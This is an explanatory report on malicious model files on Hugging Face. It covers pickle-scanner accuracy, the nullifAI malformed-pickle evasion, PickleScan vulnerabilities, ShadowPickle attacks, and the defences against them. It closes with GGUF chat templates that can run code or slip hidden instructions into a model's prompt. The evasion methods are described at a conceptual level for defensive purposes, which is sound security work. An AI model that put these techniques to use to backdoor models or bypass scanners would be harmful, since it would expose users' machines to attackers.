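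Ali and Case also ran four open-source scanners on 10,000 models uploaded in spring 2026. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but a manual check confirmed only 8 as malicious. The other 557, or 98.6%, were false positives. This is close to JFrog's figure, and the researchers have no stake in JFrog's products. But because a flag from any one scanner counted, a single oversensitive scanner could have added many false alarms. The test also did not include Guardian or JFrog's scanner.

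Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, checked the Hub's actual pickle-scanning labels. They looked at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The Hub had results for 8,859 pickle files in these repositories:

- 5,840 had the label "safe"
- 2,998 had the label "caution"
- 21 had the label "unsafe"

Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious behaviour, so every "unsafe" label in this sample was a false positive, though there were few of them. Most of the files were YOLO models that used getattr, as in JFrog's example more than a year earlier. The result covers popular repositories, where attacks are probably less common than among obscure copies. It also doesn't show how many of the "caution" labels were justified.

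They also ran PickleScan themselves on 706 harmless files, made up of those 21 and 685 pickle files for which the Hub had no valid result. It flagged 177, or about 25%. This is not an estimate for the whole Hub, because the sample includes every file the Hub had marked unsafe and none it had marked safe.

The difference from PickleScan's 16 false positives in the table is still surprising, because Qin and colleagues later added the same 252 harmless models to their benchmark. Their overall false-positive rate of 28.7% implies that PickleScan flagged about 95 of those models, roughly six times as many as Ali and Case reported. The most likely explanation is that Qin and colleagues counted warnings about unfamiliar imports as well as known dangerous ones. If so, the measured error rate depends heavily on which warnings a researcher counts.

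All three research groups were also promoting their own tools, which gave them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing scanners. But unlike JFrog, they published enough detail about their samples for others to examine the comparison.

Searches for actual attacks give another rough check on Protect AI's totals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hub models from spring 2026, or one in 2,560. At these rates, the 1.41 million repositories Guardian scanned would contain about 180 to 550 malicious models, but it flagged 51,700. Both searches will have missed some attacks, and they cover different periods, but the gap is large enough that most of Guardian's warnings were very probably about harmless models.

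The scanners also missed many of the 41 attacks. ModelScan found 12, PickleScan 23 and ModelAudit 38. ModelShield found all 41, but Ali and Case had used it to identify the attacks, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy.

One of the 41, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, was disguised as a Qwen2 model. When someone loaded it, the file connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of a command shell. In its first three days, it had 108 downloads and none of the Hub's scanners flagged it. The attacker had packaged the pickle in an old PyTorch format that some scanners do not read properly. The file size was a more obvious clue, because the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes.

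## nullifAI: malformed pickles that ran despite scanning

Unusual packaging had helped malicious models get past the Hub's scanners before lqc_model appeared in 2026. In January 2025, ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reported two repositories whose PyTorch files contained a reverse shell, a program that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The Hub had not marked either repository as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the evasion technique nullifAI.

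nullifAI exploited a difference in how Python and PickleScan handled broken pickle files. Python executes a pickle's instructions as it reads them. PickleScan, at that time, could not report a dangerous instruction if a later part of the file was broken. A pickle that called a harmful function before the broken part could therefore run that function without triggering a warning.

### How Python runs a pickle

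Python treats a pickle as a program for a small interpreter. The interpreter keeps a stack of objects, which most instructions add to or take from, and a memo, which is a numbered store for objects that will be used again. It runs each instruction once, in file order, until it reaches one called STOP. Whatever is then left on the stack is the loaded object.

Python's *pickletools* module lists a pickle's instructions without running them. The example in its documentation is a pickle of the pair (1, 2), which takes up 10 bytes. The pickle's instructions give the format version, put 1 and 2 on the stack, combine them into a pair, save the pair in the memo and stop.

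A pickle can fetch a function that already exists in Python and have Python call it. *We R in a right pickle with all these insecure serialization formats* (Schulz, 2024) lists four instructions that make this possible. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a function, REDUCE calls it, and INST does both. According to comments in Python's source code, the pickle interpreter has no loops, conditions or arithmetic and "no function calls". The last point is true in the sense that a pickle can't define a function or jump to another part of itself.

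Someone could, for example, write a pickle by hand that calculates the square root of 9:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | Notes the version of the format | Empty |
| GLOBAL math sqrt | Imports the math module and fetches its square-root function | sqrt |
| BININT1 9 | Adds the number 9 | sqrt, 9 |
| TUPLE1 | Turns the 9 into a list of arguments | sqrt, (9) |
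| REDUCE | Calls sqrt with that argument | 3.0 |
| STOP | Returns 3.0 as the loaded object | Empty |

Python does not check whether a function called by a pickle, such as a square root, belongs in a model file. With version 2.3, released in 2003, Python's developers removed the safety checks that earlier versions had made and stopped suggesting that strangers' pickles might be safe, according to comments in the source code.

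If the file above ended right after REDUCE, Python would report an error because it never reached STOP, and the user would get no object. But Python would already have calculated the square root, and the error would not undo that. This is harmless with a square root, but if the function writes a file or connects to a server, the file or connection is still there after the load fails.

### The two repositories

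The two repositories were glockr1/ballr7 and one in the account who-r-u0000 whose name was a long row of zeros. ReversingLabs lists four malicious files, two from each repository, but only one internet address that the code connected to, so the same person or group probably made both repositories.

In each case, the malicious Python came at the beginning of the pickle. It was a reverse shell written for more than one operating system, and it connected to a hardcoded address. A reverse shell makes the victim's computer open the connection, which helps the attacker because many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

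The files had two unusual features, one of which was their archive format. PyTorch normally packs a model's pickle and weights into a ZIP archive, but these were 7z archives. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. PickleScan added support for 7z files only in the following month, which fits this explanation, since it could not check the imports inside an archive it was unable to open.

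The pickles themselves were also malformed. The stream of instructions broke soon after the malicious call, and the researchers failed to decompile the rest. They do not say whether the attacker did this on purpose. It may have been an accident, since inserting code at the start of an existing pickle could easily damage what follows, and the 7z archive may already have been enough to hide the code.

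ReversingLabs discusses only PickleScan in detail, so it's also unclear whether the Hub's other scanners flagged the files. Guardian already covered the Hub by then, but it may have missed the two models or may not have scanned them.

ReversingLabs' own product, Spectra Assure, raised three alerts because the pickles could run code, start new processes and use the network. These alerts led the researchers to read the code and find the reverse shell. Like Guardian, the product flags what a file can do, and the company accepts that these abilities don't always indicate malicious intent. The company recommends that developers document any custom actions a model needs and keep them out of the saved model data.

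### A valid file and a broken one

ReversingLabs made its own test files to find out whether a scanner would still detect a dangerous function in a broken pickle. The files used a harmless action in place of the reverse shell. The first was a valid pickle that created a file called my_file.txt and wrote text into it.

The researchers then made a broken version by inserting one byte, the letter X, just before STOP. In a pickle, X marks the start of a piece of text, and the next four bytes should give its length. Only one byte remained, the one that had previously meant STOP, so Python read it as part of the length, ran out of data and reported an error.

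| Test file | Result in PickleScan | Result of loading it in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pickle | Security warning | Python created my_file.txt |
| Pickle with the extra X | Error, with no dangerous function reported | Python created my_file.txt, then reported an error |

Since the two pickles differed by only one byte, the break must have caused PickleScan to miss the function. The flaw didn't depend on the attacker's use of the 7z archive format. This one pair of files proves that the flaw existed, but it doesn't show whether anyone else had exploited it.

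ReversingLabs explains that PickleScan first validated the file and looked for dangerous functions only if the file was valid. This order is wrong for a security check because Python starts running instructions without validating the file first. It makes sense for a program that needs to interpret the file's contents, since that may be impossible if the file is damaged.

PickleScan did at least report an error, but whether that stops the file depends on how people or other programs treat errors. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, PickleScan ends with one of three codes: 0 if it did not find malware, 1 if it did and 2 if the scan failed. If a company automatically scans every model its staff download but blocks only files that produce a 1, a file that makes the scanner fail gets through. Accepting only files that produce a 0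 is safer. This will sometimes reject a harmless file that PickleScan can't read, but a truly broken pickle is of little use anyway.

On the Hub, such an error might have shown up only as a missing badge, which a visitor could easily overlook.

### Removal and repair

ReversingLabs reported the two models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs announced its findings in a press release on 6 February (ReversingLabs, 2025). By then, Hugging Face had changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles.

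According to piwheels' *picklescan* page, version 0.0.18 came out in November 2024, so it was the current version at the time of the report. Version 0.0.19 followed on 29 January, nine days after the report and eight days before publication. It was the only release in that period, so it probably contained the fix, unless Hugging Face first changed only the copy it runs itself.

To find a threat in a broken pickle, a scanner has to keep the imports it read before the error and compare them with its blocklist. In the experiment, the call that created my_file.txt came before the X, so a scanner that works this way would report both the function and the error. It doesn't need to parse the rest of the file, because Python can't run anything after the error either.

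Safety CLI's *Picklescan*, a copy of the release notes, lists 7z support as the only change in version 0.0.20, released on 12 February. The public version of PickleScan therefore could not open 7z archives until six days after the technique became public. piwheels lists no dependencies for PickleScan, and Python's standard library can't read 7z files, so people who run the scanner themselves probably need to install a 7z package for the check to work.

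These repairs improved how PickleScan reads files, but when someone loads a broken pickle, Python still runs it up to the point where it breaks. PickleScan also still relies on a blocklist, and ReversingLabs mentions that another security company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code but were not on the list. VulnCheck's *picklescan* describes a later reading error that also hid malicious pickles, in versions before 0.0.27, which came out in August 2025.

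ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them and make them as safe as possible. A ban would have avoided the problem, but many existing models depend on pickle files. Hugging Face chose to allow them, so it has to repair its scanner whenever someone finds a new way around it.

### How dangerous the two models were

The two models, ballr7 and 0000000, were unlikely to harm many people. PyTorch's usual loading function, torch.load, can't open a 7z archive by default, so a victim would have had to notice the format, unpack the file with another program and then load the pickle inside. Few people would do that for models with such uninformative names.

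The attacker also didn't try to attract users by imitating a popular model such as DeepSeek or Qwen. ReversingLabs thought the repositories looked more like a proof of concept for a new method. In the company's press release, co-founder Tomislav Pericin likewise distinguished the files from "active threats", although he argued that the failure to detect them pointed to larger problems. ReversingLabs reports no victims, and it had little reason to play down the danger because it sells a competing way to detect such files.

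The payload was a real reverse shell, however. Unlike the command in JFrog's calculator example, it gives control of the computer to whoever runs the server at the other end. That person might have been a researcher testing the Hub's defences or a criminal preparing for an attack. The files alone aren't enough to tell which, because either would have needed a working connection to test the method fully.

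The flaw in PickleScan was more dangerous than the models that revealed it. An attacker could have put a broken pickle in an ordinary ZIP archive, so that torch.load would open it, and given the repository a name like that of a well-known Qwen fine-tune. PyTorch's restricted loading, now the default, would normally block the harmful function, but older software or software that disabled the restriction would have run it.

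This attack would still have had one weakness: a broken pickle always ends in an error, while a valid malicious one can still load a working model. Many users would probably assume the download was damaged and try again, which would run the code a second time, but an experienced user might look into the error and find the cause.

Among DeepSeek and Qwen models, the flaw mattered only for copies that contain pickles, since the official Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 weights are in safetensors. The later lqc_model, disguised as Qwen2, is a more practical version of the attack.

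### Reports of a larger nullifAI attack in 2026

In May 2026, more than a year after Hugging Face removed the two models, the name nullifAI reappeared in reports of a much larger attack. The confusion seems to have started with The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), published on 8 May. The article covers several separate findings about Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing skills, or add-ons, for the AI agent OpenClaw.

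ReversingLabs used the name "nullifAI" for two repositories, but a reader of The Next Web's article could easily conclude that it covers many more models. The article cites Protect AI's Hub-wide count of unsafe or suspicious issues and JFrog's discovery of more than 100 models that could run code, then describes "the attack technique, known as 'nullifAI'", including the 7z compression. Protect AI's total covers every kind of warning, most of them probably about harmless models.

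The article also reports that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub and traced 335 of them to one operation, ClawHavoc. The Next Web distinguishes these attacks from nullifAI, noting that the attacks on the two sites used different techniques.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Two Pickle Attacks on Hugging Face in 10 Days* (2026), which cites that article, combines them into one event. It describes nullifAI as a coordinated attack on Hugging Face and ClawHub, identified on 8 May 2026, with hundreds of affected models and about 341 malicious entries on ClawHub. It adds that its sources did not identify the researchers who discovered the attack and that Hugging Face had not yet responded.

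Tech Jacks Solutions' account is wrong on most points. Its date is when the news article was published, not when any attack occurred. The researchers were from ReversingLabs, and Hugging Face responded within a day, in January 2025. The 341 entries came from Koi Security's separate study of ClawHub. The account also says the payloads stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency, but the two nullifAI models contained a reverse shell.

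The other "attack" in the title is a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software. The flaw became public on 29 April 2026 and also involves loading pickles, but Tech Jacks Solutions describes no attack that used it. The supposed pattern of two attacks in ten days is therefore one newly disclosed flaw and one incident from the year before.

These mistakes affect Tech Jacks Solutions' advice. It tells companies to check their records for models downloaded around 8 May, but nobody could have downloaded either nullifAI model from its original repository by then. It also warns that 7z compression defeats PickleScan, although 7z support had been available since February 2025. Its broader advice to load unfamiliar models in isolation and not to rely on PickleScan alone is still sensible.

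*nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software supply chain attacks, is more accurate. It records two malicious pickles with a reverse shell, their removal within 24 hours and the change to PickleScan. It gives February 2025 as the discovery date, which is when the findings became public.

Hugging Face and ClawHub both hosted real malware in 2026, under other names. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*, researchers at the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 developer accounts on ClawHub. They also found attackers using Hugging Face repositories to store Windows, Linux and Android malware that other malicious programs could download.

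## Later ways past PickleScan, and the defences against them

After nullifAI, PickleScan could handle broken pickles and 7z archives, but researchers soon found other ways to hide a dangerous function from it. By late June 2026, stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* listed 22 flaws in the tool with entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Seven entries are dated 2025 and 15 are dated 2026. All 15 of the 2026 entries appeared within five days in June, and PickleScan's developer had fixed those flaws by early March, so the higher count for 2026 isn't evidence that the tool got worse.

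In about a third of the 22 cases, PickleScan read a file differently from the program that loads it, so it never reached the dangerous function. Most of the others were gaps in the blocklist: PickleScan found the function but had no entry that matched it. The table gives examples of both:

| Flaw | Type | What PickleScan did wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1716 | Blocklist | Permitted pip, the program that installs Python packages | 0.0.21 |
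| CVE-2025-1889 | Reading | Skipped pickles with unusual file extensions | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | Reading | Crashed if a ZIP archive gave one file two names | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-71325 | Reading | Overlooked text at the very start of a pickle | 0.0.27 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | Reading | Trusted the file extension | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Reading | Stopped at a wrong ZIP checksum | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | Blocklist | Permitted submodules of blocked modules | 0.0.31 |
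| CVE-2025-71323 | Blocklist | Permitted ctypes, which gives direct access to memory | 0.0.33 |
| CVE-2026-53875 | Reading | Failed to recognise some older PyTorch files | 1.0.3 |
| CVE-2026-3490 | Blocklist | Permitted a function that finds other functions by name | 1.0.4 |

### Files that PickleScan misread

JFrog found three of these flaws and reported them on 29 June 2025. Two of them, described in JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), were reading errors.

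CVE-2025-10155 let attackers get a malicious pickle past PickleScan by changing its file extension. PickleScan treated any file ending in .bin or .pt, which are common extensions for PyTorch files, as a PyTorch archive. If an attacker gave a plain pickle the extension .bin, the scan failed with an error and missed the malicious code. PyTorch's loading function identifies the format from the file's contents, so it still ran the pickle.

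CVE-2025-10156 allowed an attacker to stop PickleScan from opening a model file by changing the checksums in its ZIP archive. A ZIP archive stores a checksum for each file inside it, a number computed from the file's contents, so that an unpacking program can detect damage. PickleScan unpacks archives with Python's standard ZIP library, which stops when a checksum is wrong. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, and its developers switch this check off, so PyTorch loaded the altered file as usual. Unlike nullifAI's broken pickles, the file produced no error that the victim might notice.

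In both cases, PickleScan reported that the scan had failed. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason. Following this advice would have stopped both attacks.

Users waited about ten weeks for the fix. JFrog dates it to 2 September 2025, and piwheels dates the release of version 0.0.31 to 8 September. There is little sign that attackers took advantage. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) includes a 17 September assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded a demonstration but no attacks.

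According to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the error with text at the start of a pickle affected ModelScan and the Hub's pickle scanner as well as PickleScan.

The error with older PyTorch files shows why these differences are hard to eliminate. PyTorch recognises such a file by a magic number, a fixed value that marks the format. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) explains that PickleScan looked for this number among the pickle's instructions, whereas PyTorch loads that part of the pickle and checks the result. A pickle that calculated the number instead of stating it would pass PyTorch's check but not PickleScan's. To always get the same result as PyTorch, PickleScan would have to run the pickle, which a scanner must avoid.

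### Functions missing from the blocklist

The third flaw JFrog found, CVE-2025-10157, was a gap in the blocklist, slightly different from those Checkmarx had found earlier. The blocklist included asyncio, a Python module that can start other programs, but PickleScan matched only exact module names. A pickle that named asyncio.unix_events, a module inside asyncio, did not match the entry, so PickleScan rated the import "Suspicious" instead of "Dangerous".

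Three more advisories followed on 3 March 2026, all about version 1.0.3. The first, GCVE's *GHSA-G38G-8GR9-H9XP* (2026), describes functions in Python's standard library that can run operating-system commands or other programs but were missing from the blocklist. It refers to at least seven modules, though its table lists eight functions from six. Some of the modules have harmless purposes, such as generating unique identifiers or reading email. PickleScan reported "No issues found" for the test files. The same functions had also passed version 0.0.21, released a year earlier, so this was an old, unnoticed gap.

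Python's profile module, which measures how long a program takes, can run code through a class called Profile or through a separate function called run. GitLab's *GHSA-7wx9-6375-f5wh* (2026) reports that the blocklist had an entry only for the class's version.

The most serious of the three advisories concerned pkgutil.resolve_name, a standard function that takes the name of a Python object as text and returns the object. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) explains that an attacker could use it to obtain any function on the blocklist. The pickle's list of imports would contain only pkgutil.resolve_name, because the forbidden function's name was stored as text. Scanners have the same problem with getattr, but getattr was already well known, while pkgutil.resolve_name was not on the blocklist.

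Version 1.0.4, released on 2 March, the day before the advisories, fixed all three problems. PyPI still listed it as the current release in June 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* warns that blocking pkgutil does not solve the general problem, because an attacker may find another function that looks things up by name.

In the first of these advisories, PickleScan marked the eight functions as suspicious but still gave clean results, because it does not count suspicious imports as issues. It labels an import suspicious if it is on neither its safe list nor its dangerous list. A company that looks only at the final count would accept the file, but a visitor to the Hub would probably see a caution beside the same import.

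### The Art of Hide and Seek

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for gaps in pickle scanning and tested what they found on four scanners: PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, the Hub's version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online scanner.

Liu and colleagues began with the routes by which a machine-learning library can end up loading a pickle, which may be inside an archive, for instance, or inside a compressed file within an archive. They found 22 such routes in five libraries and put an obviously dangerous function at the end of each. Nineteen of the routes got past all four scanners. Protect AI's scanner did best, at least partly covering the other three.

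This result is less serious for language models because 12 of the 22 routes depend on compression methods in Joblib, either directly or inside an archive for NVIDIA's NeMo. Pickled weights for a Qwen or DeepSeek copy would normally go straight to PyTorch's loading function, which accepts plain pickles, ZIP archives and an old TAR-based format. The scanners covered the first two, at least for PyTorch files, but missed the TAR format. PyTorch stopped producing TAR files years ago but can still load them.

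Liu and colleagues then looked for errors that would make a scanner stop before it found the dangerous function. They found nine, six of them in Python's ZIP library, and seven of the nine got past all four scanners. JFrog's checksum flaw works in the same way. Two of the nine errors affected both PickleScan and ModelScan. PickleScan's developer had fixed the error with text at the start of a pickle by version 0.0.27, released in the same month as the paper. The error with the magic number appears to be the flaw fixed in version 1.0.3 in February 2026, about six months later.

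The largest part of the study concerned the blocklist. The researchers searched Python's standard library and three common packages (NumPy, SymPy and pandas) for functions that pass their arguments on to a dangerous function such as exec. An automatic analysis narrowed the candidates to a few hundred. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote test attacks for them, and a program ran each attack and returned any error messages to the model for another attempt. This produced 104 working attacks, and the researchers added 29 by hand, for a total of 133 usable functions. Of these, 68 can run any code the attacker chooses, and most of the others read or write files.

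Protect AI's scanner again did best, but it missed 89% of the 133 functions. The other three scanners missed all or nearly all of them. The rate for the Hub's scanner is debatable, because the Hub lists every import and leaves visitors to judge unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, arguing that many of the functions have harmless-sounding names and that people stop reading the list after enough false alarms. That seems true of most users, although the list would have given a careful one some warning.

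Protect AI responded to the findings by improving its scanner and paying the researchers $6,000. Keras closed one of the loading routes in version 3.9.0. TorchServe's developers considered another route an intended feature of their program, which runs PyTorch models on servers. NVIDIA fixed one route in NeMo but postponed work on a second for a year, saying it could not fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable".

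PickleScan seems to have been slow to start detecting these attacks. Version 0.0.32 came out in November 2025, three months after the paper. When Pradhan and colleagues later tested it on 57 of the attacks, it detected seven.

### ShadowPickle

The attacks so far use functions that are already on the victim's computer. In ShadowPickle, which Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker arranges for the victim to install the dangerous function along with the model. There are three versions:

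- The pickle calls a function from a public Python package that can run commands. The researchers found 20 such packages by searching PyPI, the main index of Python packages, for the word "execute".
- The pickle calls a function in a Python file that the attacker supplies with the model.
- The pickle calls OrderedDict, a standard Python class that many allowlists permit. The attacker has already persuaded the victim to install a package that replaces OrderedDict with an altered version, which behaves normally until it receives a piece of text and then runs the text as code.

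The researchers took 1,000 popular text-generation models from the Hub and inserted each version of the attack into all of them, which gave 3,000 malicious models. For comparison, they used the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models with pickled weights, after removing any that the Hub's scanners had flagged. These are the results for five open-source tools:

| Tool | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) | Public package detected (of 1,000) | Supplied file detected (of 1,000) | Altered OrderedDict detected (of 1,000) |
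|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan 0.0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.5 | 2,834 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PyTorch 2.9.1, weights-only loading | 54 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 907 | 953 | 821 |

Pradhan and colleagues report that the altered OrderedDict evaded detection 63% of the time on average across the five tools, though results varied widely between them. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every attack because they rely on blocklists that contained none of the functions the attacks used. Fickling found every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. ModelTracer, which runs the model and monitors what it does, raised no false alarms and found most of the attacks. It missed some that only read a file and printed the contents, because it does not treat those actions as harmful.

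PickleScan 1.0.4 would probably do no better against the public packages, because the recent additions to its blocklist are mainly functions in Python's standard library. An attacker can also publish a new package at any time.

The researchers also uploaded examples to the Hub. The scanners from JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal flagged none of the three versions. The Hub's PickleScan marked the first two as suspicious because it did not recognize the functions, but it passed the altered OrderedDict.

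All three versions of ShadowPickle, however, require the victim to install a package or download an extra file, and the first two also require the victim to turn off PyTorch's weights-only loading. Model pages do sometimes tell users to install packages, usually through a requirements.txt file, but only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories had one. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a tampered package can usually run code through the package itself, without a malicious model, so the OrderedDict attack shows the risk of installing unfamiliar packages as much as the risk of loading pickles.

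### Blocklists against allowlists

JFrog and the people who reported the 2026 flaws disagree about whether scanners should use a blocklist or an allowlist. JFrog acknowledges that a blocklist can't anticipate new attacks but argues that a good research team can keep one up to date. It also warns that a strict allowlist slows development and leads people to switch it off. The advisory that GCVE reproduces recommends an allowlist. It calls the blocklist approach "fundamentally flawed" because researchers can discover dangerous functions faster than a developer can block them.

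JFrog sells access to a blocklist that its own team maintains, but it is correct in saying that people turn off strict protection. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo explicitly disables PyTorch's weights-only loading because its models would not work otherwise.

PickleScan's record nevertheless supports the case against blocklists. Its developer published 20 versions between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, many of them to add functions missing from the blocklist, and the last still had to fix a gap that made the whole list useless. For files that contain only weights, an allowlist also has much smaller drawbacks than JFrog suggests, because they need very few functions.

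#### Fickling

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, can examine a pickle before it is loaded or control what it may import during loading. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the second use, in which a developer adds one line to a program and Fickling then blocks any import not on its allowlist. This would stop the functions Liu and colleagues found, and pkgutil.resolve_name, as long as none of them is on the list.

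In the ShadowPickle test, Fickling's scanner flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, mostly because its allowlist lacked functions that ordinary PyTorch files need. After the researchers added the functions that PyTorch permits to the allowlist, the scanner still flagged 2,374 harmless models, though nearly all at a lower severity, and missed all 1,000 attacks that used the altered OrderedDict. It had previously caught these attacks because it flagged OrderedDict in any file, whether or not someone had tampered with it. It detected them again once the researchers added a check for replaced standard modules.

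These figures are for the scanner in version 0.1.5, so they may not apply to the allowlist that Fickling enforces during loading. The package has also changed since then. Trail of Bits' *fickling 0.1.11* (2026) lists a newer version dated 6 May 2026.

#### A stricter PickleScan

PickleScan could also work as an allowlist if it treated every unrecognised import as dangerous. This rule would have caught the standard-library functions in the March 2026 advisory and the first two versions of ShadowPickle, which all used unrecognised imports. PyPI's description of version 1.0.4 mentions no such setting, but a company that runs PickleScan inside its own software could apply the rule to the imports PickleScan reports.

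Strict mode would raise more false alarms, as the conflicting tests of PickleScan on the same harmless models suggest. It wouldn't stop files that PickleScan can't read, unless the company also rejected files whose scans failed. It would also pass the altered OrderedDict, because its name is familiar.

#### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's weights_only setting has a major advantage over a scanner because the program that loads the file also enforces the rules. No second program can read the file differently, so an attacker gains nothing from a wrong checksum or a misleading extension. The setting permits a short list of functions for rebuilding tensors and simple Python objects. It became the default in PyTorch 2.6.0.

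The share of harmless models that the restriction blocks depends on the kind of model. In the ShadowPickle test, it blocked only 54 of 3,000 harmless language models, or 1.8%. It blocked more than a third of the harmless models that Kellas and colleagues collected, because these came from many different libraries. YOLO models from the company Ultralytics are a common example of files that need the restriction turned off.

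The altered OrderedDict got past weights-only loading. The 39 detections in the table were accidents caused by where the researchers had inserted the attack, and after they moved it PyTorch detected none. Pradhan and colleagues believe their attack was the first to get past weights-only loading, but PyTorch had already fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights_only turned on. Unlike that flaw, their attack needs a tampered package on the victim's computer. With an added check for replaced standard modules, PyTorch's restriction stopped all 3,000 attacks and refused no additional harmless models.

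#### PickleBall

PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each type of model, instead of applying one short list to every model or having no list at all. It analyses the source code of the library that created a model to work out which functions a legitimate model of that type could need, and enforces the list when someone loads the file. A YOLO model could therefore use YOLO's own functions, which would be blocked for a language model.

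In its developers' test, PickleBall rejected every malicious model, but it also rejected 20.2% of the harmless ones, fewer than weights-only loading did. PickleBall also needs the library's source code and the name of the model's class, so Pradhan and colleagues considered it impractical for thousands of models and left it out of their test. Nobody appears to have tried ShadowPickle on it. An altered OrderedDict would probably get through, because PickleBall also allows or blocks functions by name and many PyTorch models legitimately use that class.

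### A DeepSeek or Qwen copy offered only as a pickle

The official weights are in safetensors, so a copy that exists only as a pickle is unusual. There may be an innocent reason, such as old training software, but the user loses the protection of safetensors and gains nothing in return. For a plain mirror or a popular fine-tune, the simplest solution is to download another version in safetensors.

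If the model isn't available anywhere else, a PickleScan result is useful mainly when it is bad. A dangerous import is a reason not to load the file, and a failed scan should be treated the same way, since many of the attacks work by making the scanner fail. A clean result shows only that PickleScan could read the file and found no function on its list. Every attack in the ShadowPickle test got a clean result.

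Weights-only loading is the better protection, and for an ordinary language model it costs very little. A user who has to open such a file should take these precautions:

1. Use a current version of PyTorch and leave weights_only on.
2. Stop if PyTorch refuses the file. It accepted more than 98% of popular language models with pickled weights, so a refusal means that this copy needs something most others do not. Instructions on the model page to turn the restriction off are not a good reason to do so.
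3. Do not install packages or download Python files just because the model page asks for them. Transformers already contains the code for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, so a fine-tune of either should rarely need anything more.
4. Load the file in an isolated environment the first time.
5. Save the loaded weights as safetensors and use that file from then on, so that nobody else has to open the pickle.

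## GGUF copies: chat templates and what code scanners miss

People who run DeepSeek or Qwen on an ordinary computer usually download a GGUF file, so the attacks on pickles don't affect them. But the chat template in a GGUF file is a program. If the software runs it without proper restrictions, a malicious template can execute code on the user's machine. Even with those restrictions, the template can add hidden instructions to the text the model receives. The Hub's scanners look for malicious code in the template but not for hidden instructions.

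*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Hub had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and that GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models on the site. Most of the GGUF files that people use come from third parties, although Alibaba's Qwen team publishes some itself.

### From conversation to prompt

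A GGUF file has three parts. The header gives the format version and the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata contains the network's dimensions, the tokenizer and usually a chat template, under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`. The rest of the file holds the weights. A typical safetensors repository spreads the metadata over several JSON files, according to NobodyWho, a project for running models locally. A single GGUF file is more convenient, but it puts the template inside a binary file of several gigabytes, where few people would look for it.

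A language model receives one long piece of text and has no built-in idea of who wrote which part. The template supplies that structure. When someone sends a message, the software does the following:

1. It collects the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. The system message holds general instructions, often from the developer of the application.
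2. It runs the template on this list. A Qwen template goes through the messages in order and writes each one between a marker that opens a turn and a marker that closes it.
3. At the end, the template writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
4. The software converts the result into tokens, and the model continues the text from there.

The template runs again on the whole conversation with every new message. It can contain conditions and loops because models need them, for instance to describe the tools a model may use or to switch its reasoning on and off. The user normally doesn't see the text the template produces.

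### Templates that run code on the host

These templates are written in Jinja, a Python library whose expressions can use Python objects. For example, a template can use `name.upper()` to put a name in capitals. The same dot notation can reach an object's internal attributes. Every Python object refers to its class, and from there a template can reach the other classes in the running program and finally a function that starts operating-system commands. Security researchers call this server-side template injection (SSTI).

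Jinja has a sandbox, a restricted mode that stops a template from reaching these internals, but developers have to turn it on. The developers of llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models, had not done so. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2024-34359, which has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 and affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, until version 0.2.72 fixed it.

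The researcher who reported the flaw used a Qwen model to demonstrate it. He downloaded a compressed version of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat from Qwen's own account and overwrote its chat template using a hex editor, a program that displays and changes individual bytes. When someone loaded the altered file and started a chat, the template created a harmless empty file on the computer.

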